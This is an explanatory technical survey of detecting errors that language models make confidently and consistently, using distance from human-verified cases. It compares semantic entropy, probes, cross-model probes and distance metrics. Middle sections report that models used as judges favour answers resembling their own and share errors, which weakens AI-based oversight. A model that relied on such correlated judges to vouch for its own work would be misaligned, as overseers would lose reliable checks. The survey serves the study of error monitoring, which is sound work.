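# Finding errors a model makes confidently and consistently, using distance from verified cases

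## What confident, consistent errors are and why distance might find them

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. For some questions, however, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a car needed washing and that the car wash was 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the model did not recommend driving in any of twenty runs. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek failing in the same way and attributes the failure to salience bias, in which the models answer as though only distance mattered because the question states the distance as a number and leaves the need to bring the car unstated.

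Suppose a company runs an assistant on such a model and employs a few people to check its answers. They cannot read everything, so the company samples fifteen answers to each question and sends the question to a person only when the answers disagree. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists human review among the steps that high uncertainty usually triggers. But all fifteen answers to the car-wash question would recommend walking, so nobody would check it. Such consistent errors are not rare. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), twelve models gave the same wrong answer to 12.1–27.0% of multiple-choice questions however the experimenters reordered the options.

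One way to look for such errors is to measure how far an output is from cases people have already checked, regardless of how confident the model is.

### The basic terms

Confidence is a number that a model or method assigns to an output to estimate how likely it is to be correct. For an image classifier, it is usually the probability of the top label. For a language model there are several options, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) test two in *Too Consistent to Detect*: the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. A confident error is a wrong output with high confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs with confidence 0.8 are correct.

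Self-consistency is the degree to which repeated samples from one model give the same answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, compute it as the share of samples that match the most common answer, so twelve matches out of fifteen give 0.8. (The term also refers to the technique of sampling several answers and returning the most common one.) A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in every sample. To identify these errors, Tan and colleagues take the model's answer with randomness switched off, draw fifteen more with it switched on, and require all sixteen to mean the same thing. They treat two answers as having the same meaning if each logically implies the other. If even one of the fifteen differs in meaning, they class the error as "inconsistent".

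Confident errors and self-consistent errors overlap but are not the same. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a wrong answer every time and still assign low probability to the words in it, so checking probabilities might catch an error that checking agreement misses. Jo's counts show that the car-wash error is consistent, but Jo did not record confidence, so the error is only presumably confident.

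A verified case is an input and output whose correctness a person has checked. The reference set is the collection of cases from which distance is measured. Ideally it would consist of verified cases, but many studies use training data or held-out data instead because it is already available. This matters because a training example's correct label does not by itself show whether the model gets the example right.

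Distance also has to be measured in some space. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Such a list is the network's representation of the input or output. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, suggest thinking of the list as coordinates in a space with very many dimensions. Two inputs that produce similar activations are close together in that space, whether or not a person would call them similar.

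### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

As Althoubi (2026) explains in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, people trust agreement among a model's answers because they expect an unsure model to answer differently on different samples. They therefore treat agreement as evidence of correctness and use a vote to discard the scattered answers.

Taking the most common answer over many samples works for random errors, which vary from sample to sample. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples and the other 60% spreads evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10% and the right answer wins the vote. If the whole 60% falls on a single wrong answer, that answer wins, and drawing more samples only makes the wrong result more certain. The model's accuracy per sample is 40% in both cases. Althoubi measures the difference by the probability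 that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem match, which is one in six when the errors are spread evenly and 1 when they are all the same.

Repeated errors are systematic, meaning that something about the question and the model keeps producing them. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the agreement among wrong samples to a stable preference for one wrong answer to a given question, though they leave open where the preference comes from. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) describe an older example of one possible source in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They imagine a classifier trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Color separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn color and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will consistently label white dogs as cats with high confidence.

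White dogs are a blind spot for this classifier, meaning a group of similar inputs that it often gets wrong with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data generally cluster like this in certain regions of the input space. If they do, an input's location can help identify errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal.

### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that among outputs with equal confidence, those farther from verified cases are wrong more often. In symbols, if c is the confidence and d the distance, then for a near distance d₁ and a far distance d₂,

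P(correct | c, d₁) > P(correct | c, d₂).

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, define a very similar problem, which they call "proximity bias". A classifier has it if, at some confidence level, its accuracy depends on how near an input lies to its neighbors in a held-out validation set. Accuracy can be higher or lower for the far inputs. In their made-up example, half of all inputs lie near their neighbors and half lie far away. The model is right on 90% of the near inputs and 50% of the far ones, and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input. It is perfectly calibrated because its overall accuracy is 70%, but its confidence can't help a reviewer decide which outputs to check. A reviewer with time to check half the outputs would find five out of every six errors by checking the far half.

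Without the condition "with equal confidence", the hypothesis could hold simply because the model is less confident about far outputs, and distance would then only repeat what confidence already shows. Much evidence that looks favorable does not rule this out. For example, Philipsen and Moeslund measured how well a network could compress and rebuild three-dimensional scans, and found that the error grew with the distance to the nearest training sample. But their reference set was training data, and they had no confidence score to hold constant. Their error was also a degree of misfit, while the hypothesis is about answers that are either right or wrong.

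The reasons to expect more than this are an analogy and an assumption. Philipsen and Moeslund compare the method to a doctor reading a scan with the help of similar images from confirmed cases. The comparison holds only if the network behaves smoothly, so that what is true of a case is mostly true of its close neighbors. An output surrounded by cases that people found correct would then be more likely to be correct than one with no checked cases nearby.

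The white dog shows how using distance could fail. A classifier that has learned to sort by color may well represent a white dog much like a white cat. If the reference set is full of white cats that the classifier labeled correctly, the dog will be close to them even though its label is confident and wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that for their own method to do better than a blind search, the available features must be able to characterize the errors. Their method can use features the classifier ignored, but a method that uses the classifier's own representation may not have them.

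### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers have worked largely separately on detecting unusual inputs, wrong outputs, and wrong outputs that the model is confident in. The idea of using distance draws on all three lines of work.

The oldest line of work concerns wrong outputs. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1957 work on pattern recognition, which gave classifiers a reject option. Under Chow's rule, as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) explains it, a system answers only when the probability of the most likely class is high enough, given how serious a mistake would be. This is now called selective prediction. The rule is the best possible one if the probabilities are right, but it accepts confident errors because the model gives those wrong answers too high a probability.

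Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognize unusual inputs, meaning those from a different distribution than the data a model or detector was fitted on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) date the field's growth in deep learning from 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a classifier's own uncertainty as a simple baseline. By 2018, Lee and colleagues were measuring distances between representations. Most of the distance scores in use come from this literature.

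An unusual input need not lead to an error, though. A classifier that has only seen photographs of cats may still recognize a cartoon cat. Ordinary inputs can also produce errors. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked "What is a third divided by a half?", took "a third" to be 3, and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The measured disagreement among ten samples was zero. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a monitor that flags only unusual inputs therefore rejects some correct outputs and misses errors on familiar-looking inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection commonly give catching wrong predictions as their purpose, but score their methods on how well they detect a change of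 distribution. A good score on that test is weak evidence that a method catches errors.

The search for confident errors goes back to Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who in 2015 separated "known unknowns", errors made with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", errors made with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues framed the search as finding as many errors as possible when a person who knows the truth can check only a limited number of confident outputs. Uncertainty is of little help in choosing which outputs to check, because the model is confident in all of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, using a benchmark of common misconceptions that models tend to assert confidently. On that benchmark, a measure of disagreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

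### How studies score a detector

Ten invented outputs are enough to explain the measures that studies report. Six are correct and four are wrong.

| Output | Confidence | Distance from reference set | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| B | 0.9 | 2 | no |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | yes |
| D | 0.9 | 4 | yes |
| E | 0.5 | 5 | yes |
| F | 0.9 | 6 | yes |
| G | 0.9 | 7 | yes |
| H | 0.9 | 8 | no |
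| I | 0.9 | 9 | no |
| J | 0.5 | 10 | no |

AUROC is the probability that a random error gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct output, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four errors and six correct outputs make 24 pairs. With distance as the suspicion score, H, I and J each score higher than all six correct outputs, and B scores higher than only A. The error therefore scores higher in 19 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.79. With low confidence as the score, most pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.54.

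Coverage is the share of outputs a system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Accepting every output with confidence 0.9 gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of three in eight, or 37.5%, only slightly below the 40% error rate of the whole set. Accepting the eight outputs nearest to verified cases instead gives the same coverage and a selective risk of 25%. Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often plot selective risk at every level of coverage. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits this curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener.

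The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) summarizes such a curve in one number. It divides a score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. Rejecting outputs at random leaves the expected error rate at 0.400 at every level of coverage. A perfect ranking, which rejects all the errors first, lowers the average error rate over the ten possible levels of coverage to 0.113, and ranking by distance lowers it to 0.258. Distance therefore achieves a reduction of 0.142 out of a possible 0.287, which is a PRR of 0.50. Confidence, with ties broken at random, has a PRR of 0.07.

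Distance does well here because the example is built that way. These figures still do not test the hypothesis, because they cover all ten outputs, including J, a low-confidence error that a confidence check would have caught. A confidence-matched comparison keeps only the eight outputs with confidence 0.9. One of the four nearest to the reference set is wrong, compared with two of the four farthest. Within this group, distance has an AUROC of 0.73, while confidence has exactly 0.5 because every value is the same. B is a confident error close to the reference set, so reviewers using a distance threshold would have to read nine of the ten outputs to catch it.

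## Why confidence and agreement miss some errors

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability 0.97 each time it is asked. The probability that fifteen independent samples all give that answer is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%, so a company that calls in a reviewer only when the samples disagree would miss the error that often.

Drawing more samples can show how strongly a model favors an answer, but not whether the answer is right. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.97, a hundred samples will all agree only about 5% of the time, so flagging any disagreement would catch about 95% of these errors. But it would also send reviewers about 95% of the correct answers that the model gives with the same probability.

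Voting has the same weakness. For the model described earlier, which gives the right answer in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a majority of fifteen samples is wrong 79% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Training methods that reward a model for matching its own majority answer also push it toward the wrong answer in such cases. Voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it did so on 56.6% of the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another. Using the level of agreement to decide how many samples to draw changed accuracy by at most 0.002 compared with always voting over 64 samples.

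Agreement still tends to rise with correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports rank correlations between the two of 0.20 to 0.59, which are weak to moderate but always positive. The correlations were lowest for the strongest model tested. When at least 80% of that model's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1 but cautions that the data came from students' runs in a graduate course, with no record of the exact model version.

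### How detectors do on self-consistent errors

Counting agreement is harder when answers are free text, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form this is

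H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. Ten samples with a single meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Higher entropy means more suspicion.

Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to find "confabulations", which are wrong, arbitrary outputs. They describe these as only a subset of the false statements that models make. When a model repeats the same error in every sample, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as when it gets a fact right every time.

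Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters and whether other detectors do better. They drew their fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely word. They counted errors on two sets of questions, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia), for nine models: five from the Qwen2.5 series with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 series with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors, but resampling can't reveal as large a share of them. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

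For the comparison of detectors they built two test sets per model and dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged correctness, and a manual review disagreed with it on one answer in 300. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
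|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy drops from the best of the three training-free detectors to slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. The same drop occurs with the other three models, where its AUROCs on these errors range from 0.36 to 0.54 across both datasets.

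The definition of these errors explains much of that result. Tan and colleagues selected the errors because their samples agreed, but did not select the correct answers that way. Some correct answers vary in meaning from sample to sample, so they look more suspicious than errors that never vary. An AUROC a little below 0.5 is therefore roughly what we would expect.

The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. Average log-probability and the model's judgment of its own answer both do much worse on self-consistent errors, so a model also tends to be confident in the errors it repeats. The probes' performance drops less. Each probe is a small neural network trained on labeled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong from the model's representation at the answer's last word. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86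 on self-consistent errors across the four models. Probes tested on a dataset they had not trained on usually did worse. The representation therefore contains information about these errors that the model's confidence does not, but even using the representation, they are harder to distinguish from correct answers than other errors are.

### Where the confidence comes from

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. Such errors would show that a model can be confidently wrong without having learned something false. They first kept the questions that a model consistently got right over six attempts, then asked them again in a slightly different setting. In one version, the questions came from a child who wanted help with a school project, and in the other, they were part of a dialogue between two students, Alice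 and Bob, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes. When the model now answered wrongly, they checked whether its confidence exceeded a threshold set to separate right answers from wrong ones with as few mistakes as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers passed the confidence check. This held for three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word), the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from its instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

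Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred on the same questions in both settings more often than chance would predict, which suggests they are not just the high-confidence cases that any large set of errors would include. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap was 17%, compared with about 3% for random sets.

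The 10–40% range doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal use, because Simhi and colleagues chose prompts to provoke errors and left out every question on which the model consistently takes a falsehood to be true. The errors they studied might also be easier to expose, since the model answers correctly when the question is worded plainly. Rewording doesn't expose every error, though. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example from a medical dataset in which Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version make the same mistake, but the instruction-tuned version gives the same wrong answer consistently.

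In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that difference on a larger scale. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted errors with a confidence of at least 0.95.

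The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. Each post-trained model made 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were factual errors.

Confident errors rose by a larger factor after post-training than confident correct answers, which increased only about two to four times, so the models' generally higher confidence does not fully explain the rise in confident errors. Suppose a system accepts every answer with confidence of 0.95 or more. Its selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is between 2.6% and 3.9% for the base models and between 10.5% and 25.6% for the post-trained ones, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts. A company that set its threshold on a base model and then switched to the post-trained version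 would have an error rate several times higher among the answers it accepted.

Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models bare questions without that format, the models made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. Their counts for the same model differ between experiments (Mistral-7B's base version made 97 confident errors in one and 63 in another), so the rough size of the effect is more reliable than any single ratio.

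They also followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through a published training sequence:

| Stage | Errors with confidence ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63 |
| After training on example answers | 258 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 621 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 852 |

Huang and colleagues blame the third stage's confident errors partly on its objective, a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the better and the worse answer without limit, even where the model has no knowledge to justify the gap. They tested a version that caps the gap. It produced only 2.4% fewer confident errors than standard DPO after one round of training, and 35.3% fewer after eight. The cap helps most when developers train for longer than they need to, and even then most of the confident errors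 remain.

Many of these errors are also consistent. When Huang and colleagues resampled at temperature 0.7, 68% of the confident errors in the post-trained Mistral-7B and 72% of those in Qwen3-8B persisted. At temperature 1.0, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, but the right answer still came up in only about one sample in nine. The number of errors that count as self-consistent therefore depends on the temperature, and a model that stops repeating an error may still answer wrongly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the post-trained ones.

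Huang and colleagues tried five other fixes that leave the model unchanged, including telling the model to admit uncertainty, asking it to review its own answer, and sampling ten answers. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

The model's internal activations were more useful. On 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors from versions of Mistral-7B, linear probes on the middle and late layers had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.82. All of these outputs had a confidence of at least 0.95, so the correct answers and errors were closely but not exactly matched on confidence. In a similar set from the post-trained Mistral-7B, differences in confidence above 0.95 gave an AUROC of 0.66 on their own.

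Reasoning before answering can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. In all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were harder to correct by voting.

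Weighting each vote by confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain majority vote. For one model, a high probability on the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when reasoning was on. A confidence threshold that works in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other.

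### Asking a second model

If a model's own signals can't be trusted on these errors, a second model might help detect them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

They used this in what they call a cross-model probe. The second model doesn't answer the question. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a separate probe, trained on the second model's representations, estimates whether that answer is wrong. A weighted average then combines the two probes:

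score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂.

s₁ is the error score from the probe on the first model, s₂ is the score from the probe on the second model, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that Tan and colleagues set on validation data. The method takes little compute because the second model processes the answer only once, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need ten to twenty extra answers per question.

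For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The gains were larger, from 0.05 to 0.10, for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which is closer to real use because incoming questions may differ from the labeled ones.

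It is less clear that the gains come from the two models having different blind spots. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Second model | Weight λ | Probe on second model alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
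| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing. Qwen2.5-72B comes from the same series as the first model, yet it helped almost as much as the large Llama model. Most of the gain with the large models seems to come from having a more capable model read the answer. The small models are better evidence that models have different blind spots, because each alone did slightly worse than the first model's probe but still improved results when combined with it, though only by 0.01 and 0.02.

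If capability is what matters, the method is harder to use on the strongest models, because there isn't a much stronger model to read their answers. A company would have to use another model of about the same ability, and the method would then depend on the two making different mistakes.

### Errors that models share

Several groups have measured how often different models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate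 models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because the two figures have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second model got right. If the second model were wrong on a hypothetical 16% of those questions, and gave the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Tan and colleagues' criterion was also strict, because the second model had to repeat the error in every sample. Their questions were open-ended, so two models that erred independently would seldom give the same wrong answer. An overlap of 9.6% is therefore still evidence of shared errors, though it is low enough for a second model to be useful.

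Since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, the figure may also be too optimistic for two models of equal ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a reason to think so. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so a fair comparison has to remove that agreement. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

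where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

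Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Kim and colleagues found that a judge also overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

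More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use

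n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For these three it gives 1.4. (The formula describes how much independent evidence the votes contain, and it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.) Difficult questions alone might make good models fail together, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did, left the correlation between the frontier models almost unchanged on that dataset.

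Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was more accurate (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%). So the second models whose errors are most independent may also be the least able to detect a mistake.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a second opinion catches confident errors. The median verdict of three stronger language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors made by Jev, a decision model that graded answers against a rubric, so the panel would have caught only one. Grading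 is partly a matter of judgment, so in some of these cases the models may have reasonably disagreed with the human label.

These papers do not refute the cross-model probe, because they compare the answers and verdicts that models give. The probe takes a representation as input and is trained on labeled errors, so it might detect a mistake that the second model would have made too. Tan and colleagues tested the probe only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and in most of their comparisons the second model was larger than the first.

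They did not test a distance score, so their results don't show whether distance from verified cases would find self-consistent errors. The drop in their probes' performance is a reason for caution, because a distance score computed from the same representations would use the same information. If its reference set contained only correct cases, it would also lack the labeled errors that the probes learned from. Its possible advantage over a second model is that people have checked the reference cases, so the labels don't depend on another model that may have made the same mistake.

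## How distance from verified cases is measured

To measure distance, a researcher chooses a reference set, turns each case in it into a vector, stores or summarizes those vectors, and compares a new case with the result. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a short version of this procedure. The researchers run the reference data through a model, scale every vector to length 1, and find each one's distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the set. They sort these distances from smallest to largest to choose a threshold. With 1,000 reference cases and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance. A new case counts as an outlier if the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor is greater than the threshold.

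The tolerance determines roughly how many ordinary cases the threshold will flag. The number of flagged cases that are wrong and the number of errors that fall below the threshold depend instead on the earlier steps, starting with what the reference set contains.

### Choosing the reference set

A short distance means something different for each kind of reference set:

| Reference set | What a short distance shows |
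|---|---|
| All training data | The model trained on something similar |
| Held-out data | Similar inputs occur in data the model didn't train on |
| Cases verified as correct | The model got something similar right |
| Correct and incorrect cases, kept apart | The model got something similar right or wrong, depending on which group is nearer |

Tests on image classifiers by Xiong and colleagues give a reason to measure distance from held-out data rather than training data. Among images far from their neighbors, accuracy was about 32 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images, compared with 0.6 points among images close to their neighbors. A correctly labeled training image is therefore weak evidence about a new image nearby, especially where reference cases are sparse.

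Pitsiorlas, Tsantalidou and colleagues (2024), in *A Latent Space Metric for Enhancing Prediction Confidence in Earth Observation Data*, studied a model that predicted mosquito numbers in parts of Italy and Germany from satellite and terrain data, with trap counts as the true values. They discarded every training case with an above-average error, then measured the average distance from a new case to the three nearest remaining cases. This distance correlated with the size of the error at 0.36 in Italy and 0.46 in Germany, while geographic distance had almost no correlation with it. They did not repeat the measurement with the high-error cases included, so it is unclear how much discarding them helped.

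A general-purpose language model has no usable training set to measure from. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that its training data is extremely large and usually not public. Even if the data were available, they expect the model would perform well on some of it and badly on the rest. Closeness to training text would also be a poor sign of correctness, because an answer that repeats a misconception common in that text would be close to it and still be wrong.

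Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, avoided this problem by using models trained for a single task. They trained one model to summarize BBC articles and used 10,000 examples from its training data as the reference set. The reference outputs were the summaries supplied with the articles, not ones the model had written. These summaries show how the model represents good summaries, but not which articles it summarizes well.

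Vazhentsev and colleagues instead built their reference set from the model's own answers. They ran the model on questions with known answers and kept only the responses that passed a correctness test, which improved their results. On five datasets, the response had to match the known answer exactly. On the others, it had to score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement that runs from 0 to 1. This automatic test is weaker than having a person check each response, and some partly wrong answers probably passed. On a set of medical questions, a threshold of 0.3 worked better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, and better than 0.8, which excluded some right ones.

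Such a reference set is specific to one model. A company that switches models must recompute all the vectors, and its reviewers must check any answers that have changed.

### Turning a case into a vector

Each layer of a network produces its own vector, and as Philipsen and Moeslund explain, later layers represent higher-level concepts. For classifiers, researchers most often use the penultimate layer, just before the one that chooses the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) compared this layer's output of 2,048 numbers per image with a 128-number output used during training. The penultimate layer was better for detecting unusual images on all four test sets.

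The best layer is less predictable for language models. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. When they computed a distance for each token, middle layers usually worked best, but on two datasets Gemma's last layer did. To avoid having to choose, they also developed a method that uses every layer:

1. Split the labeled answers into two parts.
2. Use the correct answers in the first part to fit the reference distribution at each layer.
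3. Compute each answer's distance at every layer for the second part.
4. Train a linear regression to predict answer quality from those distances.
5. Fit the reference distributions again, using both parts.

The split keeps the regression from learning on answers that also helped define the distances. It also lets incorrect answers affect how much weight each layer gets, even though they don't enter the reference distribution.

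Another choice is whether the vector should represent the input or the answer. Ren, Luo and colleagues measured both, using models with separate parts for reading and writing. For the input, they averaged the last-layer vectors of the words the model read, and for the answer, those of the words it wrote. In summarization, answer vectors were generally better at detecting unusual articles. They suggest that bad summaries look very different from good ones. On CNN articles, for example, their model often wrote only "All images are copyrighted." In translation, input vectors were better on eight of nine test sets with the relative distance explained below. All these tests measured how well distance identified text from other sources, not how well it identified bad outputs.

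Input distance is limited as a way to find errors because it gives every answer to the same question the same score. It could show that a question is unlike any that reviewers have checked, but not which of two answers to it is wrong. Measuring the answer instead still takes the question into account, because a chat model processes both together and the vectors for the answer's words depend on the question.

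An answer contains many tokens, so a researcher must also decide whether to average their vectors before measuring distance or measure a distance for each token. Suppose the reference vectors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in some direction, and an answer has two tokens at 3 and −3. Averaging the vectors first gives a distance of 0, although each token is three standard deviations from the mean. Averaging the two tokens' distances gives 3. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that per-token distances worked better on every dataset except one, where the two approaches performed about equally.

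### Distance to a mean

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance to a class mean. If class c has n reference vectors zᵢ, its mean is

μ_c = (1/n) Σ zᵢ,

and the distance from a new vector z is

d(z, μ_c) = √Σⱼ (zⱼ − μ_cⱼ)²,

where j runs over the dimensions. A detector can use the distance to the predicted class or to the nearest class.

Euclidean distance treats a step of a given size the same in every direction, even if reference cases vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

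d_M(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. When the dimensions vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each squared difference by the variance in that dimension, adding the results and taking the square root.

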